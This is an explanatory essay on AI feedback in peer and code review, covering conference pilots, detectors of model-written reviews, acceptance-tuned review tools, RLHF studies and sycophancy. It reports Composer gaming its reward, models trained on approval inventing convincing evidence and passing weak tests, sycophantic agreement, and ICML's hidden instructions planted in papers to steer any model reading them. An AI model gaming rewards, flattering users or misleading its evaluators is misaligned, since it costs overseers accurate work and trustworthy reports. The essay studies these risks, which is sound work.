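A reviewer might update a review because the feedback is right, or because making the change is easier than ignoring a message that the program chairs can also see. The paper's examples include both. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models, and the agent pointed to a table that seemed to answer the question. The reviewer then asked about a newer version of Llama and a particular dataset, which suggests they had looked at the table. Another reviewer, who had complained about a strong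 assumption, added two earlier papers that went beyond it.

A third reviewer had written that a paper covered too few visual tasks. The agent suggested two example questions for the authors, and the reviewer copied both into the review word for word. The questions may be good, but we can't tell whether the reviewer thought about them. All three reviewers count as having incorporated the feedback. By this measure, which relied on Claude's judgement, people who updated their reviews used about two-thirds of the suggestions they received.

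Two AI researchers also compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised one 89% of the time. The sample included only reviewers who had used more than 60% of their suggestions, so this is good evidence that a review usually reads better after the reviewer adopts most of the feedback. It doesn't measure the benefit to a typical review, because nearly three-quarters of the reviewers who got feedback made no substantive changes.

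Length may also have swayed the raters. Reviews that people updated after feedback grew by 80 words on average. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding anything useful.

More importantly, a clear and specific criticism can still be wrong. If Tomas had objected vaguely to Mara's gift-card line, such an agent might have helped him make the same mistaken objection in more detail. Researchers could test whether feedback makes reviews more accurate by planting faults in papers, as the code-review experiment did in programs, and counting how many faults reviewers find with and without the feedback.

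Reviewers had mixed feelings. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Review* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed and interviewed people about the ICLR agent. Kim and colleagues report that the efficiency gains came with concerns about fairness and accountability.

### Labelled reviews at AAAI-26

The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence gave an AI review, labelled as such, to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review in its main track. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. It examined each paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in turn. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The full set of reviews took less than a day to produce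 and cost under a dollar per review.

The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewers. In the first phase, each paper received an AI review and at least two human reviews. Senior committee members then decided which papers should continue. Those papers received more human reviews, and their authors could respond to all the reviews, including the AI review.

Anchoring depends heavily on whether reviewers read the AI review before writing their own, and the timetable suggests that many did not. Reviewers received a questionnaire when the reviews became available to them, either when the first-phase decisions came out or when authors began their replies. By then they would normally have submitted their own reviews. But Biswas and colleagues give no figures on how many had read the AI review first, so some second-phase reviewers may have done so.

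The pilot also can't show whether human scores converged, because every paper had an AI review and there were no similar papers without one to compare. The evidence we have is self-reported. Of the reviewers and senior committee members who answered, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not.

That is surprisingly low, because 46.6% agreed the AI review had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch. The concerns may have been too minor to change anyone's mind, or people may have relied too little on good advice. They may also have misjudged how much the AI review influenced them. About half (49.4%) said the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught.

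Of the respondents, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Respondents rated the AI reviews better than human reviews on six of nine criteria, above all for identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews focused more on minor issues and made somewhat more technical errors. These comparisons are hard to interpret because different people rated the two kinds of review. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, and an author whose paper a human has just rejected may rate human reviews harshly.

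A test with known errors is more informative. Biswas and colleagues had a model plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The full system caught 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for a single request to write a review. It caught 76.4% of the errors in correctness but only 44.8% of those concerning significance, such as a misleading account of how a paper relates to earlier work. The step that examined significance had caught 53.2% of these, so the system left some findings out of the final review, and a reader would have no way of knowing this.

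Two other conferences are running experiments that could answer questions AAAI-26 left open. According to Kim and colleagues, EMNLP 2026 shows AI reviews only to authors, and only after they have responded to the human reviews, so the AI reviews can't influence the human reviewers. For each paper a volunteer reviews, NeurIPS 2026 randomly assigns one of three conditions: no model, a model with minimal guidance, or a model with more structured guidance. The same person may therefore review some papers with a model and others without one.

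### How many reviews contain undisclosed model text?

Nobody knows how many reviewers submit a model's text as their own, and estimates vary widely. The detection company Pangram Labs classified 21% of 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated, according to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026). *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) notes that the company's analysis is not peer-reviewed.

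In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) ran two other detectors, MELD and GigaCheck, on reviews from several conferences. The ICLR 2027 figures come from reviews that became public in November 2026.

| Conference | Flagged by MELD | Flagged by GigaCheck |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| ICLR 2025 | 17.8% | 15.9% |
| ICLR 2026 | 44.6% | 16.5% |
| ICLR 2027 | 62.7% | 16.8% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 18.6% | 9.4% |
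| ICML 2026 | 51.5% | 30.2% |

The detectors agreed fairly well until 2025. Since then, one has shown a steep rise at ICLR and the other almost none. Gusev also tested them on texts whose origin was known:

| Text | Flagged by MELD | Flagged by GigaCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviews from before 2023 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Human reviews polished by a model | 39.5% | 7.7% |
| A model's rewrite from an outline of a human's points | 99.2% | 92.1% |
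| Reviews that five models wrote from the paper alone | 100% | 65.6% |

The rates in the first row are low by design, because Gusev set each detector's threshold to flag 0.1% of those reviews. The main difficulty is in the second row, where MELD flags two in five reviews whose author used a model only to improve the wording, a use many conferences permit.

Polishing can't explain all of MELD's 62.7% for ICLR 2027, though. If every reviewer had polished and done nothing else, MELD should have flagged about 39.5%. To reach 62.7%, at least 38% of reviews would have to come from heavier use, since

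0.38 × 100% + 0.62 × 39.5% ≈ 62.5%

But then GigaCheck should have flagged at least 25% of all reviews, even at its lower detection rate of 65.6%, and it flagged only 16.8%. So at least one detector must behave differently on real reviews than it did in these tests. Perhaps GigaCheck misses text from newer models, or MELD flags more kinds of polishing than Gusev tried. The true share of heavily model-written reviews at ICLR could be well below 38%, but a share close to zero is hard to believe.

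A flag also doesn't show that a reviewer concealed anything, because some reviewers will have disclosed their use. Flags are more informative at conferences that ban models, such as ICML 2025, where MELD still flagged 35.5% of the reviews of accepted papers. At ICML 2026, some reviewers worked under a ban, and 22.5% of those who answered an anonymous survey admitted breaking it. The survey left out people the conference had already caught, so the true share may be higher.

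ICML hid instructions in the papers to catch reviewers who broke the ban on using models. The instructions directed any model given the file to include two particular phrases in its output. ICML estimated the chance of even one false match among some 53,000 reviews at about 1 in 10,000. It flagged around 1.5% of the reviews and rejected 497 papers by reviewers who had broken the ban. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025) describes tests of similar hidden marks, in which an invented citation identified over 90% of marked reviews without a false accusation.

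The method is very reliable when it flags a review, but it misses most model use. It flagged only 2.9% of reviews under ICML's more permissive policy, where 91.5% of surveyed reviewers said they had used a model. It cannot detect a reviewer who reads a model's opinion and rewrites it in their own words.

### Do the scores change?

*The AI Review Lottery*, a study of ICLR 2024, concluded that AI-assisted reviews raise papers' scores and their chances of acceptance. It analysed existing reviews, so reviewers who used AI may have differed from the rest in other ways. ICML 2026 has since provided a randomised comparison.

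The conference had two policies. The conservative one banned any use of language models in reviewing. The permissive one let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Among papers whose authors would accept either policy, Kim and colleagues randomly moved 1,686 to the conservative policy and left 15,191 under the permissive one.

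On a scale from 1 to 6, papers averaged 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 under the permissive policy. ICML accepted 27.0% of papers under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive policy. In a separate comparison, reviewers randomly assigned to different policies gave the same papers nearly identical scores.

These results measure the effects of the policies, which many reviewers didn't follow. In a sample of reviews, Pangram's detector classified 58.8% as human-written for papers moved to the ban and 37.0% for those under the permissive policy. The policy therefore seems to have changed how about 22 in every 100 reviews were written. Based on the published figures, average scores could have been up to about 0.05 points higher under the permissive policy. If those 22 reviews caused the whole difference, their scores could have been up to about a quarter of a point higher on average (0.05 ÷ 0.22).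 This is only a rough limit, but it makes a large effect on scores unlikely for reviewers whose behaviour depends on the rules.

It is much weaker evidence about reviewers who leave the whole review to a model regardless of the rules. Some of them probably reviewed papers in both groups, so their effect on scores would largely cancel out. Average scores could also stay similar while decisions get worse, if a model makes reviewers too kind to some papers and too harsh on others. Gusev found that flagged reviews of a paper repeat one another's criticisms more than unflagged ones do, which could happen without any change in the average score.

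The trial also gives reason to doubt reviewers' judgments of their own work. In the survey, 76.2% of those who had used a model said it improved their reviews, and 83.7% said they had checked its output very or extremely carefully. But area chairs saw no clear difference in quality between reviews of the same paper by people randomly assigned to the two policies. Across all papers, the permissive policy had a small advantage, but adjusting for review length removed about half of it.

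### What conferences allow

Kim and colleagues reviewed the rules for 2025 and 2026, which fall into roughly four groups:

| What reviewers may use a model for | Examples |
|---|---|
| Nothing | ICML 2025, CVPR 2026, ECCV 2026 |
| Correcting and clarifying their own wording | CHI and other ACM conferences, *Nature*, *PNAS* |
| Also background help, such as explaining concepts or checking proofs | NeurIPS 2025, ACL Rolling Review |
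| No particular use ruled out, but reviewers must disclose it | ICLR 2026, COLM 2026 |

ACM conferences, *Nature* and NeurIPS 2026 all expect reviewers to form their own judgement and answer for what they submit. They differ on whether a reviewer may show an unpublished paper to a model. ACM conferences forbid it, while *Nature* allows it with secure tools. NeurIPS 2026 forbids sharing papers with models it hasn't approved, and it provides a model for its experiment.

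Rules that allow some uses of a model and prohibit others are hard to follow as well as to enforce. Among ICML reviewers under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one use that the policy explicitly prohibited, such as brainstorming criticisms. Another 40.7% had used a model to check technical correctness, which the policy didn't mention. Some reviewers blamed their workload, and others weren't sure what the policy allowed.

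Using a model to understand a paper can also affect how a reviewer judges it. Suppose a reviewer asks a model to explain a proof, which ICML's permissive policy allows, and the model wrongly says that the proof needs an extra assumption. The reviewer might then criticise the paper for not stating it. Because the reviewer would have formed and worded the criticism themselves, the review would comply with the policy but still contain a commission error.

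## What happens as a team and a model adapt to each other?

Conferences revise their rules about once a year. Developers change their models far more often, and many use people's reactions to choose the changes. These developers keep the version whose comments people accept most often. People, in turn, decide how carefully to check the next comment based on their experience with earlier ones. This feedback loop can improve both the model and the team, but it can also produce a model that is good at getting its comments accepted and a team that has stopped checking them.

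### How a worse reviewer can win more acceptance

Suppose 60% of the comments from the shop's named reviewer are correct. The team accepts 95% of the correct comments and 70% of the wrong ones, so the overall acceptance rate is

0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 70% = 85%

The developer then tries a second version. Only 55% of its comments are correct, but its wrong comments are more convincing, and the team accepts 90% of them:

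0.55 × 95% + 0.45 × 90% = 92.75%

A developer who optimises acceptance would choose the second version, although it is the worse reviewer:

| Per 100 comments | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 57 | 52.25 |
| Wrong and accepted | 28 | 40.5 |
| Rejected | 15 | 7.25 |

Starting from the first version, increasing the share of correct comments by one percentage point would raise acceptance by only 0.25 points, because the team accepts correct comments 25 points more often than wrong ones. Persuading the team to accept one more percentage point of the wrong comments would raise acceptance more, by 0.40 points.

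The team's own carelessness makes this worse. If the team accepts 95% of correct comments and 90% of wrong ones, an extra percentage point of accuracy raises acceptance by only 0.05 points, which gives the developer almost no reason to improve accuracy. If the team accepted only 10% of wrong comments, the same improvement would raise acceptance by 0.85 points. Over-reliance therefore harms the decision at hand and also weakens the developer's incentive to make the model more accurate.

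### Products tuned on people's reactions

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, gives a simple example of such a reward for Tab, its feature that suggests code as a programmer types. The model earns 0.75 when the programmer accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the programmer rejects it, and gets nothing if it stays silent. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for a suggestion is

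0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains by making any suggestion with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. This sensibly reduces annoying suggestions, but the formula doesn't account for whether the code is right. At the shop, a wrong comment would receive an average reward of 0.45 if people accepted it 70% of the time, and 0.65 if they accepted it 90% of the time.

Cursor's review agent, Bugbot, is closer to the shop's named reviewer. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Building a better Bugbot* that the company tunes it on the resolution rate, the share of flagged bugs that authors have fixed by the time they merge the change. A language model reads the final code to determine which bugs were fixed. Across 40 major experiments, the rate rose from 52% to more than 70%, and the average number of bugs flagged per review from 0.4 to 0.7.

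This measure is stricter than counting closed threads, and Cursor also tests Bugbot on code in which people have marked the bugs. But the resolution rate would still count Mara's deletion of the gift-card line as a success. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) warns that a high rate of applied edits or closed threads isn't by itself evidence that the faults were repaired.

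Zhao makes the opposite mistake in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, assuming that Bugbot was wrong about all of the 48% of bugs that authors left unresolved at launch. He also reports a resolution rate of 78% for Bugbot and 47% for GitHub's Copilot. In the study of Python projects, which counted closed threads, Copilot scored slightly higher than Cursor's agent. The projects and possibly the versions differed, but the choice of measure may also affect which product looks best.

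Bugbot can also adapt to a single project. It turns downvotes, replies and human reviewers' comments into rules for later reviews, and Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support* says it drops rules that stop being useful. If Tomas explained the gift-card line once, such a rule could save him from correcting the same comment every month. But of these three kinds of feedback, only human reviewers' comments can reveal what Bugbot missed. If Ines stops reading the code because Bugbot usually does well, nobody will report the log, and Bugbot will get no feedback showing that it misses such leaks.

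A reward can also produce bad results for reasons unrelated to persuasion. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says the company originally optimised Copilot's code suggestions for acceptance, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple ones. GitHub added other measures, including how many accepted characters stay in the code. An early version trained with rewards then favoured long suggestions padded with explanatory comments, which GitHub had to penalise.

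*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a faster loop for Composer, Cursor's coding model. The team trains a new version on users' reactions as often as every five hours. At first they discarded attempts in which Composer gave a tool an invalid command, so it learned to give invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The team noticed both behaviors and changed the reward.

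Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are less forgiving than a simulated test, so each trick the model tries becomes a kind of bug report. That holds for failures people notice, but a wrong edit that nobody notices stays in the code. It can then count as a success, because the persistence of edits is one measure the team used to judge that Composer had improved.

Developers could reward something other than acceptance. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) has a model edit the code based on a review comment, then rewards the comment if the edit is correct. *RLHS* (2025) argues that immediate feedback encourages models to game the reward, and proposes feedback given in hindsight instead. At the shop, that would mean rating the gift-card comment after customers had started turning gift cards into cash. The rating would be far more accurate, but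 it would arrive months late, and someone would have to trace the loss back to the comment.

### Can training on approval make wrong answers more convincing?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, and developers build a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

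In one task, a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answer, and 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, it wrote short programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each one. Training barely improved correctness in either task, but people approved the output more often. They also accepted more of the wrong answers:

| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
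|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People seemed to be trying at least as hard. They spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds against 540) and ran slightly more tests. But the trained model's incorrect programs had fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for, were harder to read, and often passed every test the students wrote. On the stories, the trained model invented evidence that people found more believable.

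No person supplied the reward in the programming experiment, so its result isn't quite a test of training on human approval. The researchers had noticed that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest ones. When they rewarded correctness instead, the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the weak check caused the problem, rather than reward training itself.

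Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious flaws in the story task. The training software had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model never received the stories, so it couldn't have distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly. In their own run of the original code, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

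Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full stories and used a newer model. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while the original model's had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, it learned little and did not show the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy. They repeated only one of the three settings and had no human judges, so they haven't shown that the trained models would stop misleading people.

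In a longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's side replies that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that withholding the story imitates real judges, who have no time to read everything. The critics accept that the general risk is plausible. They also say they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of the programming result, although the software also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

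The programming result is therefore the better evidence, but it comes from one small model and ten students. The story task still shows what can happen when neither the model nor its judge has the relevant facts, as happens in some reviews. A judge who saw only Mara's forty lines, for example, couldn't know to reward a correct comment about the log.

### When models help the people who judge them

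Another way to improve the signal is to help the judges. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI trained a model, CriticGPT, to point out problems in code written by other models. Judges preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. It caught more bugs than people paid to review the code and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

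CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a judge to mark good code as bad. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone but reported fewer invented ones. They seem to have helped mainly by filtering its output, as Tomas did when he used a model privately.

A critique at least gives a reason that the judge can check, but a suggested answer may simply replace the judge's own. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people did a subjective text-labelling task, and some of them saw a model's suggested labels. The suggestions didn't make these people faster, but did make them feel more confident and shifted their labels towards the model's.

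This also made the model look better than it was. Its score on some labels rose by as much as 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the researchers measured it against labels from people who had seen suggestions. For example, suppose a model agrees with people's independent labels 70% of the time. If people who see its label adopt it in half the cases where they would have disagreed, agreement rises to 85%, although the model hasn't changed. A developer who then trains the model on those labels is partly training it on its own output.

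### Community Notes on X

Community Notes is a very large test of how people and models adapt to each other. Volunteers on the social network X write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed letting models write notes too and training them on the ratings, while people would still decide which notes appear. X accepted the first AI note writer in September 2025.

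A note can't appear just because many people like it. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, explain that the software estimates how much of each rating comes from the rater's habits and viewpoint. In simplified form,

predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The software learns these values from past ratings and shows a note only if its helpfulness value is high. Suppose 90 raters from one camp approve a note and ten from the other camp reject it. Its raw approval is 90%, but the formula attributes most of that to the raters' viewpoint, so the note scores roughly as if half of a balanced group had approved it. A note approved by 80% of each camp would score higher. A writer therefore can't succeed by pleasing only one side, but the rule offers less protection against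 a false claim that both camps find plausible.

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report the newest figures in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. In June 2026, their own AI writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed widely, yet its notes received only 22% of the ratings. The writer uses people's reactions at almost every stage. The team trained one of its models on what raters had found helpful, and another predicts whether a new note will succeed. A third monitors incoming ratings and can delete a failing note after as few as three ratings.

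X also limits how many notes an AI writer may submit each day, according to its hit rate:

hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated unhelpful) ÷ all notes counted

If 15 of 100 notes are rated helpful and five unhelpful, the hit rate is 10% (15 minus 5, out of 100), and the writer may submit 50 notes a day. At 20%, it may submit 500. Because doubling the hit rate raises the daily limit tenfold, the writer has a strong incentive to write what raters approve.

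It is uncertain whether approval indicates accuracy here. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier check in which 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but that check predates the AI writers, and they report no similar check of AI-written notes.

AI notes seem likely to have replaced some human-written ones, though the paper describes them as an addition. The daily volume of helpful notes grew by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. If the paper's AI writer still had its June share of 52% in September, everyone else produced 0.48 × 1.86 = 89% of the earlier total, so human-written notes fell by at least 11%. The periods don't match exactly, and volunteers may have written less for other reasons.

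Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had no human proposal. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people were satisfied with the AI note. Some may have been, but others may not have bothered to write their own once a note existed, and many of those posts might never have attracted a human writer even without the AI note.

X's attempt to have people and a model write notes together has done worse so far. In Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026, a model drafts a note and revises it in response to ratings and suggestions. De and colleagues studied 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts. The revisions made notes more helpful on average, but only 1.8% reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of AI-written notes and 9.0% of human-written ones. Even if the 1.8% is a share of versions rather than posts, the notes succeeded on at most about 3% of posts.

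The collaborative notes may have concerned harder posts, since 76.5% of the posts had no other note. They also had fewer raters, with a median of five, against 12 for AI-written notes and 23 for human-written ones. Only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. A review cycle has the same weakness if Tomas comments on Mara's first version and never reads the revision.

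### How people change

People also learn from the model and pick up its biases. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot showed people grids of faces and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. People leaned slightly towards "sad", choosing it about 53% of the time. An algorithm trained on their answers chose it about 65% of the time. New participants who saw the algorithm's answers became more likely to choose "sad".

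An algorithm can amplify a small bias because, when it can't distinguish two cases, it is right most often if it always gives the more common answer. If the shop's past reviewers complained about variable names slightly more often than about privacy, a model trained on their comments might comment on names nearly every time. Mara and her colleagues could then come to see checking names as the main purpose of a review.

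People's skills may change too. The Polish endoscopists' lower detection rate without AI may be one example, but a randomised experiment with programmers gives firmer evidence about learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar code library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for the others, and weren't significantly faster. The study covered a single short session, so it doesn't show whether people lose skills they already have.

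For a review team, never learning something could matter as much as forgetting it. A new colleague who always asks the model may never learn what Tomas knows about the gift-card line, and would then be less able to correct the model or give its developer useful feedback.

Ideas can also become more alike. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) found that writers who received story ideas from a model wrote stories that readers rated more highly but that were more similar to one another. The advertisements people made with an AI partner and the code reviews that started from GPT-4's draft were also more alike. If developers train the next model on such reviews, its training data will contain fewer examples of problems that only one person would have noticed.

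### When people learn to rely better

Experience with a model can also improve people's judgement. In Glickman and Sharot's study, people's own judgements became more accurate when they worked with an accurate algorithm instead of a biased one. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better on the quiz than those who let it write the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The students who worked with Alex Ivy also adjusted their ratings of it from one session to the next.

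But the faces and the quiz had right answers, while a review team often never learns whether a comment was right. What it does learn depends on how much it checks. Suppose ten in every hundred of the model's comments are wrong, and Mara catches 80% of the wrong ones she checks. If she checks all hundred, she finds eight errors. Encouraged, she checks only half of the next hundred and finds four, so the model seems to have improved. She then checks a quarter of the next hundred and finds two. The model is as unreliable as before, and Mara could see this by dividing the errors she found by the comments she checked, since eight in 100, four in 50 and two in 25 are all 8%.

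## Which habits of the model make over-reliance more or less likely?

How carefully Mara checks a comment also depends on how the model writes it. She has less reason to check a comment that agrees with her and sounds certain than one that expresses doubt. With the same workload, she could therefore rely appropriately on one model and over-rely on another that is right just as often. Developers and teams can change a model's habits, which may be easier than changing people's.

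### Whose side does the model take?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the person it addresses at the expense of accuracy. A private chat has only one person to please, but in a shared thread the model might side with whoever asked the question, the most senior person or the majority. Suppose Mara asks whether the gift-card line is redundant and adds that she thinks so. A model that sides with the asker agrees with her. If Ines also wants the line gone and only Tomas objects, a model that sides with the majority also agrees with Mara, even though only Tomas knows what the line is for.

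Most measurements of sycophancy come from conversations with a single user. To separate sycophancy from ignorance, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) kept only questions that a model answered correctly both before and after the answer options were swapped. It then measured how often a user's wrong opinion changed the answer. In all three models tested, wrong opinions over several rounds changed more answers than a single wrong opinion did. One of the models was Gemma-2-9B, which is small and fairly old, so the rates may not apply to the best current models.

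The evidence on seniority is mixed. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with users' wrong opinions regardless of the expertise the users claimed. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that handle images and text, and found that a bare statement of the wrong answer swayed them more than an appeal to authority or consensus. Under repeated pressure, the bare statement produced a sycophantic answer 51.7% of the time. Appeals to authority had more effect than appeals to consensus at first, but less when the user kept pressing.

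A senior colleague's rank may therefore matter less than how flatly and how often they state their view. Senior colleagues could still influence the model more if rank makes people blunter. The person asking may also have an advantage, because *When Truth Is Overridden* found that "I believe" swayed models much more than "They believe". If Mara writes that she thinks the line is redundant but Tomas disagrees, the model may give her view more weight because she is the one writing.

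In these two studies, however, the expert and the crowd existed only as claims in one user's prompt. The results don't show whom a model would side with if three colleagues posted from their own accounts. A multi-user test could give the model the same three opinions several times, changing only who asks, who is senior and how many people hold each view.

A colleague who misuses evidence can also mislead a model. *SWAY* (2026) describes an earlier test on factual and medical questions in which rebuttals that cited a source were the most effective at changing a model's answer. At the shop, a link to last year's returns policy might lead the model to withdraw a correct comment about day fourteen.

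### What is an agreeable reviewer's approval worth?

Suppose Tomas is 70% sure that a change is safe and asks the model for a second opinion. If the model agrees with him 90% of the time when he is right and 20% of the time when he is wrong, its agreement should raise his confidence to

(0.7 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 91%

A more agreeable model might agree 95% of the time when he is right and 80% of the time when he is wrong. Its agreement should raise his confidence only to

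(0.7 × 0.95) ÷ (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 73%

Both models give him the same answer, "looks safe", and he can't tell from one reply which kind he is using. If he mistakes the agreeable model for the other one, he will be 91% sure when he should be 73% sure, and he may skip a check that he would have done without asking. An objection from the agreeable model would still be useful, since it should lower his confidence to about 37%.

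In a group, the model's agreement can also look like an extra vote. If Mara and Ines want to delete the line and the model agrees, Tomas seems outnumbered three to one, although the model may only have repeated what they wrote.

A model can be sycophantic without saying anything false. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates agreement with a wrong claim from exaggerated praise, which can accompany a correct answer. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses four categories: validating the user's view or behaviour, softening criticism, accepting the user's framing of a situation, and backing the user in a moral conflict whichever side they take. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) points out that a model can behave in these ways without changing its underlying judgement.

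Accepting the user's framing is probably the most dangerous of these habits in a review. Mara might ask how to make the log easier for the support firm to read. The model could give her excellent, correct advice on formatting without asking whether the firm should see customers' email addresses at all. The reformatted log would then leak those addresses in a form that is easier to read.

Softened criticism is a smaller problem, but it can hide a fault. If the model tells Mara, "You might consider revisiting the boundary condition at some point," she could easily read it as a matter of taste and miss that customers who return goods on day fourteen won't get their money.

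Training on approval partly explains why models tend to agree with users. *PARROT* (2025) summarises an analysis of about 15,000 comparisons in which matching the user's beliefs made people about 6% more likely to choose an answer.

### Does "I'm not sure" change what people do?

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer that opened with a particular phrase:

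| Opening phrase | Reliance |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All these percentages are multiples of four, as they would be if 25 people had judged each phrase. With so few judgements, chance could easily explain the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure", but not the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

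These figures show that people respond to wording, but not that they make better decisions. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, gives better evidence on decisions. They asked 404 people medical questions and showed some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers expressed doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Even with the first-person wording, people still sometimes over-relied on wrong answers.

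Hedging helps most when the model does it selectively. Suppose a model leaves 100 review comments, ten of them wrong, and a hedge makes people 50 percentage points less likely to accept a comment. If the model hedges every comment, the team accepts five fewer wrong comments but also 45 fewer right ones. If it hedges only 15, including eight of the wrong ones, the team accepts four fewer wrong comments and only 3.5 fewer right ones.

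The model can hedge selectively only if its wording reflects how likely it is to be right. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that models seldom expressed uncertainty unless prompted. When researchers prompted them to express confidence, an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong. Those models are several generations old, so the figure is weak evidence of how well current models match their confidence to their accuracy.

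It is hard to test whether a model's comments are right more often when they sound certain, partly because prose doesn't state confidence as a percentage. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) collected answers worded at five levels of confidence, from high confidence to a refusal to reply, and had people annotate them so that researchers could score how sure a model sounds. A team can run a cruder test on its own reviewer by taking 50 comments that sound certain and 50 that sound doubtful, and having someone establish which were right. If 42 of the certain ones and 41 of the doubtful ones are right, the wording is almost no guide to accuracy, and people should ignore how certain a comment sounds.

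### Liking a model is different from relying on it

A friendly manner can make people like a model more without making them accept more of its mistakes, and the reverse is also possible. Much of the evidence is about how much people like a model. The higher ratings for Alex Ivy's wordier sessions and for padded peer reviews suggest that length impresses people, but neither study counted how many wrong statements people accepted.

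Presenting a system as human may affect reliance less than one might expect. In the experiments on second opinions and on physicians, labeling the advice as coming from a person or from an AI made little difference. But a name could have a different effect from a label, and none of these experiments gave the same system a human name in some groups and a product name in others.

An assistant with a human voice may have more influence, since the teams that Riedl and colleagues studied picked up words from such an assistant even after it gave bad hints. Picking up an assistant's words is closer to reliance than a rating is, although it isn't the same as following the assistant's advice.

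Researchers could test how warmth affects people's ratings and which comments they accept by writing the same right and wrong comments in a warm and a plain style. Suppose warmth raised acceptance from 80% to 82% for right comments and from 40% to 60% for wrong ones. With 90 right comments and 10 wrong ones, the team would accept about two more of each. Ratings might improve even though about half the extra comments people accepted were wrong.

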